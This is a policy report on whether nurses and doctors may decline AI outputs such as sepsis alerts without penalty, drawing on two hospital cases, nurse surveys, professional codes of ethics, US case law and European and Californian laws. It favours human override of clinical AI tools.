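# Refusal authority: letting frontline professionals decline AI recommendations without penalty

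## What refusal authority is, and what happens when nobody has defined it

Refusal authority is the defined and officially approved power of a named group of staff to decline an AI output or an AI tool without penalty, provided they use that power properly. An output is anything the system gives the professional, such as a risk score, an alert, a classification, a recommendation or a draft. The idea applies wherever trained people make decisions with advice from software, which now includes hospital wards, classrooms and benefit offices. Most experience so far comes from hospitals, which use clinical decision support systems. These systems provide predictions or recommendations to aid decisions on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

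Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, usually say that the professional has the final word. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from February 2026, the health system Kaiser Permanente describes its monitoring tools as support for clinicians, with decisions remaining with care teams. Staff cannot tell from such a statement which of them may decline what, whether they need permission, or whether a nurse who declines and turns out to be wrong will be held responsible. These gaps appear in two cases from American hospitals involving sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Because early treatment matters so much, hospitals handle sepsis by protocol, and an alert sets off a fixed series of steps.

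### Two sepsis alerts

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. He told Scientific American that he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

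An earlier Associated Press story, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), differs on two points. It says Hart raised his concern and the supervising nurse told him to follow the standard protocol, but not that he refused. It also says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, and does not mention dopamine. Neither article reports any discipline. The hospital would not comment on the case, saying only that AI "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgment, so both accounts rely on Hart's memory, and the harm he expected is his own clinical opinion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, rightly attaches "reportedly" or "purportedly" to nearly every element. The two articles agree that Hart objected at the bedside and was told to proceed, and that the rescue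 depended on a doctor being within earshot.

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal told the story of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm did not account for the patient's leukaemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, nurses had to follow the protocol for a flagged patient unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. So she drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative.

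UC Davis described the same rules differently. It told the Journal that the steps after a sepsis alert were recommended, not required, that a nurse with strong doubts should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, and that nurses did not face discipline for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". Both parties may have been sincere. The hospital may have been describing its policy, and Beebe how that policy was applied on her ward. She also has a stake in the dispute, as a union representative who sits on her union's joint nursing practice commission, according to its parent body, National Nurses United. Whichever account of the policy is right, an experienced nurse acted against her own judgment because she believed in a rule that her employer says did not exist.

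The negative test also does not show that her reasons for doubting the alert were good. A positive result would not have made her reasons any better or worse.

### Four acts that go by the name of refusal

Going by Scientific American's account, Hart's refusal was an override, a decision contrary to one particular output. It affected one patient and left the alert system running for everyone else. Strictly speaking, he declined a supervisor's order that was based on the output, and outputs commonly reach nurses this way where protocols are in force. A rule that protected only disagreement with the software would not have protected him.

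Opting out means declining to use a tool at all for a task. A nurse opts out when she switches off the software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and writes the note herself. Staff cannot opt out of some other tools. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. A nurse in that position may disagree with an alert after checking the patient, but may not skip the check.

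Stopping a tool for everyone is a much larger step. UC Davis did so with the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing in its bone marrow transplant unit from 2023. Beebe had asked for a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the rollout, as her union's contract allowed, and nurses then found the alerts too vague to act on. The hospital ended the pilot after about a year, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over the monitors it already had. Nurses supplied evidence, but the hospital made the decision. It makes sense to leave shutdowns to the hospital, because a mistaken one takes the tool away from every patient it would have helped, while a mistaken override harms one patient at most.

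The remaining act is to comply but record an objection. Beebe came close to this. Becker's reports that she had doubts and complied, but doesn't mention her lodging an objection at the time. Whether she lodged one makes no difference to the patient, but a record can help the hospital find errors in the algorithm. Twenty recorded objections from an oncology ward would suggest that the algorithm misreads leukaemia. If the nurses draw blood without recording their objections, they appear to agree with it.

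### Duty, permission and protection

People on both sides of these disputes tend to conflate the duty to use judgment, permission to override, and protection from punishment. Professional codes impose the duty whatever the employer says. The deployer grants the permission, which lets a nurse, for example, depart from the AI's output, perhaps after calling a physician. Protection limits what the employer may do to someone who used that permission in good faith and was wrong, or was right but displeased a manager.

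To its credit, UC Davis's reply contains all three: a duty (nurses should use their judgment), permission (the protocol is only a recommendation) and protection (discipline follows only a blatant breach of standards of care). Beebe was certain only of the duty. She thought that permission had to come from the physician and that she was protected only as long as she was right. A duty to use judgment is then close to a trap, because the nurse answers for the result of a decision she does not believe she may make. Beebe told the Journal that she felt "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it.

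The best numbers on permission come from a survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, which Becker's Hospital Review reports alongside the Beebe case. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Within that group of about 250, 17% (roughly 40 nurses) said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed a physician's or supervisor's permission. The union has campaigned hard against hospitals' use of AI, and nurses with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. The survey also measures what nurses believe they are allowed to do, which may differ from the policy, as Beebe's case shows. But their beliefs predict what they will do better than the policy does.

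Sometimes nobody on site has permission to override the AI. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, opens with a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for a staff member who can override the AI scheduling system. One of the real systems the report examines, Timpani, runs in more than 130 HCA Healthcare hospitals. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) relays nurses' complaints that Timpani gave them six shifts in a row and ignored their requests for days off. The evidence is thin, coming from focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60, all members of National Nurses United. HCA replied that the comments of 16 union members are no reasonable measure of the tool, and the researchers concede that they cannot say how common such experiences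 are. Still, the fictional nurse's search illustrates how a hospital can promise that humans decide and yet buy software that nobody in the building has the access rights to correct.

### Why undefined rights leave the organisation learning late

The main argument for defining refusal authority is that it helps an organisation learn about its tools' faults. When staff do not know whether they may decline an output they think is wrong, some will comply and say nothing. Others will work around the tool without recording their disagreement. A few will refuse openly, and their managers will then judge the refusal by how the patient fared. Silence and workarounds hide the tool's faults from the people who could fix them, and judging refusals by their outcome teaches colleagues to hide the faults they see. The organisation then finds out that a tool is failing when somebody comes to harm.

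An August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a healthcare market-research firm, allows a rough check on each link. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports the results.

Only 38% of the nurses felt safe overriding AI, which fits the argument about silent compliance. But the figure measures feelings, so it does not show that the other 62% went along with outputs they thought were wrong. Some of them may never have had reason to override anything.

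Silence also has a second cause, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A right to refuse would not help someone who never notices the error. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article about a hospital's sepsis-alert project, describes a doctor who advised coworkers to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The project's data scientist found such misconceptions concerning. Training might help Breslin's new nurses, but it would not have helped Beebe, who saw what she took to be an error and complied for fear of the consequences. A protected right to refuse would have helped her. The two causes also feed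 each other. According to Becker's Hospital Review, clinicians warned that staff who are penalised for overriding an algorithm will come to rely on it more. The American Nurses Association (2026) lists the erosion of judgment through overreliance next to unclear accountability among the risks its expert panel identified.

The evidence for workarounds is more direct. In the Black Book poll, 49% of nurses said they used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 52% had changed the timing of their documentation or the sequence of care to avoid negative flags. The second figure is more troubling because reordering care to avoid a flag may change what happens to the patient, and the record then shows the nurse agreeing with the tool. Still, some of this behaviour has little to do with refusal rights, since staff on a ward with too many false alarms will silence them whatever the policy on overrides.

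Judgment by hindsight has the weakest support. National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* asserts that AI creates opportunities for the "scapegoating of nurses". About 51% of Black Book's respondents said that data derived from AI feeds into performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said that managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context. Judging nurses by hindsight could do harm under those conditions. The survey and the two cases document an expectation of punishment, but no instance of a hospital punishing a nurse for declining an output. That expectation is enough to produce silent compliance, so a deployer may need to change what nurses believe will happen to them, even if it has no bad managers to restrain.

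The remaining claim, that the organisation learns only after harm, is overstated. UC Davis dropped the BioButton after a pilot, with no reported injury, and the sepsis-alert team changed its training and documentation after nurses told it what was going wrong. Both deployers had a channel for complaints about the tool, which suggests that the claim applies to deployers without one. Still, 33% of the nurses said they were less willing to report a near miss, an error caught before it hurt anyone. Near-miss reports are the main way for a hospital to learn about a fault before it causes harm, so a loss on that scale would be serious. Hart's near miss became public because he talked to reporters, and it is not known whether his hospital changed anything afterwards.

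Even if the survey's 202 respondents were a random sample, each of these percentages would have a margin of error of up to about seven points, so 38% could be anything from the low thirties to the mid-forties. The sample may well not be random. Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), a separate study of healthcare operators, describes a purposive panel, meaning participants whom the firm picked for their roles, and cautions that the findings are not national rates. If the firm recruited its nurses the same way, no margin of error applies. Black Book Research has also warned that generative AI makes it cheaper to fake survey participation. The questions cover staffing algorithms and documentation tools as well as clinical alerts, so the 38% is not specific to sepsis flags.

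TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports milder results from a survey by the publisher Elsevier, whose sample of clinicians from 118 countries included 692 nurses. Of these nurses, 53% said that AI tools give them more choice, and 51% said that their organisation governs AI adequately. But when National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in 2024, 60% said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first in adopting AI. Sponsor and sample affect all of these results, so the Black Book figures are best read as a sign that the behaviours in the argument exist and are not rare.

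The published results cannot show that undefined rights cause those behaviours, because they don't compare nurses whose hospitals have a clear rule with nurses whose hospitals have none. Clear rules of any kind were scarce in early 2025, when only 22% of nurses in an Ipsos survey for Wolters Kluwer said that their institution had published policies on generative AI.

### Is ordinary discretion enough?

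One objection is that none of this needs a new rule. Nurses and doctors have always had to decide when a protocol does not fit a patient, and an algorithm's alert is one more input to that decision. On this view, Hart's case is a success, because a nurse spotted the problem, a physician settled the matter within minutes, and the patient did not get the large volume of fluid. A formal power to refuse might also do harm, because alerts are often right. The American Medical Association's *What it takes doctors trust AI triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis system whose evaluators included researchers at Johns Hopkins. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than for patients whose alerts were not confirmed that quickly. Wards that respond quickly to alerts may simply be better wards,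 so the system may not account for the whole difference. Still, a hospital has a legitimate reason to press its nurses to act on sepsis alerts, and a nurse who declines one may be making a fatal mistake. A written rule can also reduce discretion if managers start to treat any unlisted ground for refusal as forbidden.

These are serious points, and the last is a real risk in drafting. But the counter-view relies on discretion that not everyone has. In both cases the person with recognised discretion was a physician. Hart's objection counted for little until a doctor repeated it, and Beebe believed she needed a doctor's approval to act on hers. Ordinary discretion may well be enough for a senior physician facing a risk score, but the evidence that it is enough for a nurse under a protocol is poor. UC Davis's experience counts against it. By the hospital's account, its policy was about as generous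 as an informal one can be, yet it still did not reach staff at the bedside.

A deployer could easily test whether informal discretion works by anonymously asking the nurses on one ward whether they may decline a given alert, whom they would have to ask, and what would happen if they were wrong. It could then ask their managers the same questions. If the answers matched, informal discretion would be working on that ward and a rule would add little. Widely varying answers would mean that the discretion is mainly something claimed in press statements.

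A stronger test would introduce a written rule on some wards but not others, while keeping the alert system the same. If near-miss reports and recorded disagreements stayed flat, that would support the counter-view. A rise in both would count against it, provided that reviewers who did not know the patients' outcomes also found no increase in unjustified refusals. A rise in overrides alone would not settle the question, because some of the extra refusals would be wrong.

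## What professional codes ask of clinicians who disagree with an AI system

Adam Hart and Melissa Beebe, the nurses in the two sepsis cases, answered to their profession's code of ethics as well as to their hospitals. Professional associations write many of these codes, but only licensing authorities can restrict or remove a clinician's right to practise. Neither has much say over whom a hospital hires or disciplines. The codes broadly agree that clinicians must judge an AI output for themselves, but they differ on when a clinician may decline it, whether the reason must be recorded, and which profession makes the final decision.

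### Nurses

Provision 4 of the American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) gives nurses authority over nursing practice and makes them accountable for it. Under statement 4.1, technology supplements a nurse's knowledge and skill, and nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a system fails, although an institution may sometimes share the responsibility. If Hart had given his patient the fluids and injured her, he could not have excused himself by citing the alert.

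Statement 4.1 also contains the closest thing in the code to a test for refusal. Nurses may not accept or reject "specific role demands and assignments" arbitrarily. They must base the decision on facts, including their own competence and experience and the risk to the patient. The wording does not mention AI outputs, but an order to start fluids because of an alert is surely a demand of this kind. Hart would pass the test, since he had seen the dialysis catheter. Beebe also had a factual reason, her patient's leukaemia. Because the test covers acceptance as well as rejection, a nurse would fail it by ignoring an alert because she dislikes algorithms, or by following every alert without looking at the patient.

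The code explicitly requires nurses to speak up, but it only implies a duty to refuse. Statement 3.4 requires nurses to step in whenever something endangers a patient's interests. They should raise the concern with the person involved if there is time, then with a manager, and finally with an outside authority such as the licensing board, documenting the facts as they go. The duty to refuse is implied because a nurse who must protect the patient, and who answers for her own actions, can hardly carry out an order that she believes will injure him. However, statement 3.4 also tells nurses to step in when someone violates the employer's policies, and if a hospital has made its sepsis protocol mandatory, a nurse who declines it is violating one. Provision 2 settles this conflict in principle by making the patient the nurse's primary commitment.

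The firmest rule on technology is in statement 4.4, on delegation. Nurses must not knowingly delegate nursing assessment or evaluation to "any technology-based interface", and they remain responsible for their delegation decisions even when following an employer's directive. If a hospital's alert protocol treated a risk score as the assessment and left the nurse only the steps that follow, a nurse who complied would arguably be breaching the code.

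The association warns in statement 4.2 that hierarchies, "rigid protocols" and carelessly introduced AI can limit nurses' authority over their practice. This fairly describes what Hart and Beebe faced. The association advises nurses to take part in institutional decisions and to seek help from ethics experts, colleagues in other professions and nursing organisations. Statement 7.5 adds that nurses must contribute to decisions about adopting technology, as Beebe and her colleagues did with the BioButton, the chest sensor that UC Davis dropped after a pilot. Such steps can get a bad tool removed, but they are too slow to help a nurse who has minutes to decide about one patient.

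A hospital rule that quotes the code should name the version, because the published texts differ. The e-book has "must" in two passages, one requiring factual grounds for accepting or rejecting a demand and the other requiring nurses to address barriers to their authority. On the association's website, *4.1 Responsibility and Accountability for Nursing Practice* has "should" in the first passage, and *4.2 Addressing Barriers to Exercising Nursing Practice Authority* has no "must" in the second. The association chose these verbs deliberately. According to the introduction that follows the code's *Preface*, "should" marks an obligation that does not necessarily carry a moral imperative, while "ought" marks one that does.

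The association also has a position statement on AI, *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022), which holds that AI does not replace a nurse's judgment. It advises nurses to avoid AI that undermines the profession's core values, or to adopt it only in a way that protects those values. This could support a nurse who wants to opt out of a tool altogether, but the statement gives no individual right to do so and no procedure for disagreeing with an output. It also quotes the 2015 code, even though a nursing journal republished it in May 2025, after the new code had come out. The passage on technology as an adjunct survives word for word in the 2025 code but has moved from statement 4.2 to 4.1, so a rule that copied the reference from the position statement would point to the wrong place.

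The association's newest document, a consensus report from a panel of nursing leaders it convened in April 2026, goes further on authority. According to Pennic's (2026) summary, *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, the panel wants nurses to be the "final authority in all care decisions" and considers opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability. It also warns that nurses risk their licences when care influenced by AI goes wrong, because nobody has settled how liability divides between nurse, hospital and developer.

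On its own page about the report, *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing*, the association says more cautiously that nurses must remain the "accountable decision-makers". A nurse can be accountable without having authority, as Beebe believed she was. The panel's findings are also advice on what the profession should do next, and do not amend the code. In its announcement, the American Nurses Association lists five actions, including nurse-led guardrails and a practical playbook, but none is a right to decline an output.

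### Doctors

American doctors have more specific instructions from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state licensing boards. The accountability section of its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that a doctor who departs from an AI recommendation should document the reason and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the recommendation would have fallen below the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent professional in the same situation.

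This ground for refusal is narrow. Suppose an AI system recommends one of two acceptable drugs and the doctor prefers the other. Following the recommendation would have met the standard of care, so the doctor could not refuse it on this ground. The word "generally" leaves some room for other reasons, perhaps a patient's preference, but a hospital that copied the sentence into a rule without that word would forbid much ordinary medical discretion.

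The Federation also says doctors who follow the AI's advice should be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may breach the standard of care even if the patient does well, which is a useful corrective to judging decisions by their outcomes. The Federation still asks more of doctors who depart from the advice. They have to write down their reasons and expect to defend them after a bad outcome, while doctors who follow it are not explicitly told to record theirs. Both have to document how they used the output, which narrows the gap, but a busy doctor who is unsure may still find it easier to go along with the AI. Doctors also risk discipline for poor documentation, since inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of the state boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

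The Federation disagrees with the nurses' panel about opaque systems and would not rule them out, because they may still benefit patients greatly. It expects a doctor who cannot trace how such a system works to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. Not understanding how a system works is a poor reason for refusing under this guidance, but it would be a much better one under the principles that Pennic reports.

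The guidance gives less support to a doctor who wants to avoid AI altogether. Its duties begin once a doctor "chooses to use AI", which implies that the doctor may decline, but it also warns that doctors who underrate AI may miss tools that would help their patients. Doctors have no such choice when a hospital alert appears on the screen unasked, and once a tool has produced a result, they may not simply ignore it. An article on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, points out that the guidance is non-binding but matters because the Federation's member boards have authority over doctors who use AI. A board could adopt the guidance's reasoning in a disciplinary case.

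The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, focuses on opting out of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution put to the association's private practice section, reprints the relevant policies. Part 6 of policy H-480.939, from 2019, states that doctors should not be penalised for not using AI while regulation, clinical validation and standards of care are "in flux". It also opposes hospitals, insurers or governments making AI a condition of licensure, participation, payment or coverage. This is the clearest statement against penalties in any of the American documents, but it protects only doctors who do not use AI systems and does not mention those who use one and override it. It would also lapse once standards settled, so a doctor who then avoided a well-proven tool could not rely on it.

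Under part 1(g) of a separate policy, H-480.931, there should generally be a qualified human able to intervene in medical decisions or override an AI model's output. The association defines a qualified human as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. Part 2(b) bars documentation tools from generating records on a doctor's behalf without that doctor's consent and final review. A doctor who dislikes the software that drafts notes from consultations can therefore cite this policy.

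These policies, including the newest ones from the association's annual meeting in June 2026, are mostly positions the association will argue for before legislators and regulators. A doctor cannot enforce them. According to the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, AI should be an assistive tool under physician oversight, and decision support should give doctors evidence they can understand and evaluate. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that such tools must work at the direction of the treating physician. This implies that the physician may decline their recommendations, but neither account mentions penalties for doing so.

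The General Medical Council sets professional standards for British doctors and controls the medical register. Its core guidance is *Good medical practice*. The edition that took effect in January 2024 requires doctors to act promptly when they think patient safety may be seriously at risk, and to keep clear records of their decisions. These general duties cover a doctor who believes an AI output would harm a patient. The Council can remove a doctor from the register, but it does not regulate hospitals as employers.

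The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) comes closest to describing refusal authority in full. The association, an international federation of national doctors' organisations, wants patients and clinicians to have ways to question, review or override AI recommendations "when appropriate". It opposes making AI use a condition of licensure, participation or reimbursement. It is also the only one of these bodies to address override data, the records of who followed or departed from AI outputs. It says hospitals should track how AI recommendations relate to final clinical decisions, but should not repurpose data about clinicians to penalise them. Hospitals could learn from refusals this way, but national law or their own policies would have to put the two recommendations into effect.

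### Who has the last word

The nursing and medical bodies give final authority to different people, so a hospital cannot adopt all their positions literally. The World Medical Association wants a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care. The American Medical Association's qualified human is also a physician. The nurses' panel, as Pennic reports, gives nurses the final say in all care decisions.

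The World Medical Association's principle would have helped in Hart's case, because a doctor would have had to look at the alert before anybody ordered fluids. But it would also have made Hart's refusal provisional, lasting only until the doctor arrived and chose the treatment. This is roughly what happened, and it suggests that the documents can be reconciled if each profession decides within its own field. A nurse may then decline to carry out a step she thinks is dangerous, but may not substitute a treatment that only a doctor can order. Provision 4 of the nurses' code supports this reading, since it gives nurses authority over nursing practice and not over medicine.

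The table sets out what each document requires on the three points that matter most to someone drafting a rule.

| Document | Is declining an output a duty or a permission? | Does the clinician have to record a reason? | Does it bind the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Nurses Association, 2025 code | Implied duty if the output endangers the patient; the grounds must be factual | Yes, when reporting a concern about practice | No, though it binds nurse managers as nurses |
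| Stokes, position statement | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | No |
| Nurses' 2026 consensus report, as summarised by Pennic | Implied permission, through "final authority" | Unmentioned | No |
| Federation of State Medical Boards, 2024 guidance | Duty to judge every output; permission to depart, generally if following would breach the standard of care | Yes | No |
| American Medical Association policies, reprinted by Tyroch | Permission for physicians to override, and to avoid AI while standards are unsettled | No reason required, but AI use that affects care should be in the record | No |
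| General Medical Council, *Good medical practice* | Implied duty, from general duties on patient safety | Doctors must record their decisions | No |
| World Medical Association, 2025 statement | Permission to question or override | No individual reason; hospitals should track recommendations against decisions | No, it only makes recommendations |

### Clinical refusal and conscientious objection

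Hart refused because he thought the fluids would injure his patient. Conscientious objection is different because it rests on the clinician's own moral beliefs, as when a nurse who believes abortion is wrong declines to take part in one. People easily confuse the two because both may cause the clinician distress and take courage. Beebe described her experience as "moral distress", although her objection to the blood test was clinical.

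Conscientious objection and clinical refusal differ in what would satisfy the person refusing. A conscientious objector is satisfied if someone else provides the care. The General Medical Council, for instance, lets British doctors opt out of a procedure because of their beliefs, provided that they do not discriminate and that patients know they can see another doctor. A clinician who refuses on clinical grounds believes that the patient should not get the treatment from anyone. If the charge nurse had treated Hart as a conscientious objector, she could have fully respected his objection by asking the next nurse to start the fluids, but the patient would have been in just as much danger.

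Clinical and moral grounds for refusal also need different kinds of scrutiny. Colleagues can check a clinical reason against the patient, for example by confirming whether a catheter is in place or the kidneys are working. They can ask whether a moral belief is sincere, but clinical tests cannot show whether it is correct. The nurses' code reflects this difference. Statement 4.1 calls for facts and an assessment of risk. Statement 5.2, on conscience, excludes objections based on personal preference, prejudice, convenience or arbitrariness, and forbids nurses to object to care because of attributes that are part of a patient's identity.

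Statement 5.2 sets further limits that suit moral objections but would not work for clinical ones. The nurse must balance her objection against the patient's right to care and make it known as early as possible so that others can take over. A nurse who objects to a procedure on principle can usually tell her manager months ahead, but Hart could not have given notice of an objection to fluids for a patient he had not yet met. If a hospital put AI refusals under its conscience policy, it would exclude most of the cases where refusal might save a patient. The policy would also give nurses little protection, because the code says that conscientious objection may not shield them from formal or informal consequences.

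Opting out of a tool can be harder to classify. A nurse who believes it is wrong in principle for a machine to influence who gets treatment has a moral objection. She can announce it in advance, and a hospital might give the task to someone else. A nurse who turns off note-taking software because a frightened patient has not agreed to it is applying her profession's standards on privacy and consent, which she would expect every nurse to follow. Financial concerns produce similar borderline cases, since statement 5.2 lists "economically driven care" among the possible conflicts with personal values. If an AI system recommends an early discharge, a nurse may object that hospitals should not put savings first, or that this patient will not be safe at home. She may well believe both. The safety concern should be the reason for delaying the discharge, because a colleague can check it without sharing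 her views on hospital finance.

### Does a code protect the person who refuses?

A nurse whose hospital disciplined her for declining an alert could cite statement 4.1 and argue that she did what her profession requires. This argument is most useful before a licensing board, which judges her by professional standards. It may also help in an internal hearing, particularly if the hospital's policies refer to the code. If she recorded a factual reason for declining, her critics would have to explain why a competent nurse should have acted differently.

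The code gives her much less to use against her employer. The nurses' association cannot order a hospital to reinstate her or pay her lost wages. Statement 3.4 acknowledges that reporting a concern may put a nurse at substantial risk even when she does it properly, but says she is still obliged to report it. Statement 6.3 suggests that a nurse may have to resign if her hospital repeatedly ignores nurses' concerns, and it recommends collective action, including bargaining and strikes.

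The code can best influence a hospital through managers who are nurses. Under statement 6.3, nurses in leadership roles must respond to concerns in a way that preserves other nurses' integrity. Statement 4.4 adds that they should let nurses express concerns, and even refuse an assignment for which they feel unprepared, without fear of reprisal. The code applied to the charge nurse who told Hart to proceed as well as to Hart. It also applies to a chief nursing officer who approves an alert protocol, and a nurse could reasonably ask that officer how the protocol fits with the ban on delegating assessment to technology. But the passage on reprisal covers a nurse who feels unprepared for an assignment. It does not describe Hart or Beebe, who were both confident that they understood the patient better than the algorithm did. The passage also does not apply to a human resources department or a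 chief executive who is not a nurse.

A code can even make it riskier for a clinician to refuse an AI recommendation. Nurses are accountable for what they decline as well as for what they do, and the Federation expects a doctor who departs from AI advice to defend the decision if it turns out badly. Clinicians who follow these codes may therefore face questions from both a licensing board and an employer about the same refusal.

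American courts have sometimes considered whether a professional code can protect an employee from dismissal. Most employees in the United States work at will, so their employers may dismiss them for almost any reason, but many states prohibit dismissals that violate a clear public policy. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against a doctor who had objected to testing a drug that contained saccharin. The court accepted that a professional code may sometimes express public policy, but thought that a code serving only the profession's own interests probably would not.

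Five years later, in *Warthen v. Toms River Community Memorial Hospital*, a New Jersey appeals court applied this reasoning to a nurse. She had refused to dialyse a terminally ill patient who, by her account, had twice suffered cardiac arrest and severe internal bleeding during the treatment. She described her objections as moral, medical and philosophical, and relied on a clause in the nurses' code of the time that let nurses decline care they personally opposed. The court held that this clause benefited the nurse and not the public, and it upheld the ruling for the hospital.

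*Warthen* suggests that the distinction between conscience and clinical judgment can affect a case as well as a policy. A nurse in Hart's position could rely on the duty to protect patients, which serves the public far more obviously than a clause about a nurse's personal opposition. That should give her a better argument under *Pierce*. It would still be only an argument, based on one state's decisions from about four decades ago that did not involve AI, and she would be making it after losing her job. A nurse needs a statute, a contract or a written promise from the hospital to know, before she refuses, that her employer cannot punish her.

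## What laws and union contracts grant so far

A law or contract can give a clinician authority to decide against an AI output and stop her employer from punishing her for doing so. By the autumn of 2026, lawmakers in Europe and California had granted clinicians some authority, most of it taking effect in 2027 or later, but very little protection. The European Union has promised both authority and protection to staff who check automated decisions at companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Two American bills proposed both for clinicians. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) was still in committee at last report, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's version, AB 2575, on 30 September 2026.

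| Instrument | Whom it covers | Authority to override | Protection from penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Yes | No | Duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Staff who oversee automated decisions at labour platforms | Yes | Yes | Adopted; national laws due by 2 December 2026 |
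| Right to Override Act (S. 2997) | American health professionals | Yes | Yes | Bill in committee |
| California AB 1979 | Licensed clinicians | Yes, in general terms | Not expressly | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employees in any field | No | Only against discipline based on software alone | Signed; starts on 1 July 2027 |
| California AB 2575 | Workers giving direct patient care | Yes | Yes | Vetoed |

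### Human oversight in European law

The main duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These include software that triages emergency patients or helps public authorities decide who receives benefits, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop such systems. Under paragraph 4(d), a provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. A provider would probably be in breach if it sold a hospital a high-risk system that no one there had the access rights to correct.

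Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the role. A hospital that appointed overseers but forbade them to override anything would not meet this requirement.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff for oversight, so a hospital could give the job to a physician or a central monitoring team. Its bedside nurses would then have no authority under the Act. In such a hospital, the Act would not have helped Adam Hart, who refused to start fluids for a patient with failing kidneys, because someone else would have had the power to override the alert.

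Neither article mentions dismissal or discipline. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but a nurse who declines an alert is not reporting a breach. Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They give hospitals good reason to take oversight seriously, but they would not compensate a nurse who had lost her job. Her protection would have to come from national employment law or a collective agreement, both of which Article 2(11) allows to go further than the Act.

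Nobody can rely on either article yet. An amending law delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as triage and benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A sepsis alert that counts as a medical device would generally fall under the later date.

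The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, goes further for a much smaller group. It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website and use software to allocate jobs, rate workers or suspend their accounts. Article 10(2) requires these platforms to have enough people to oversee such decisions. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal or its equivalent, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job as overseers.

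If the software proposes suspending a courier for repeatedly missing deliveries, and a reviewer rejects the suspension because the courier was in hospital, the platform may not discipline the reviewer, even if her decisions cost it money. Article 10(5) separately requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. Without protection for reviewers, a platform could meet that requirement on paper by having someone approve every suspension and firing anyone who refused.

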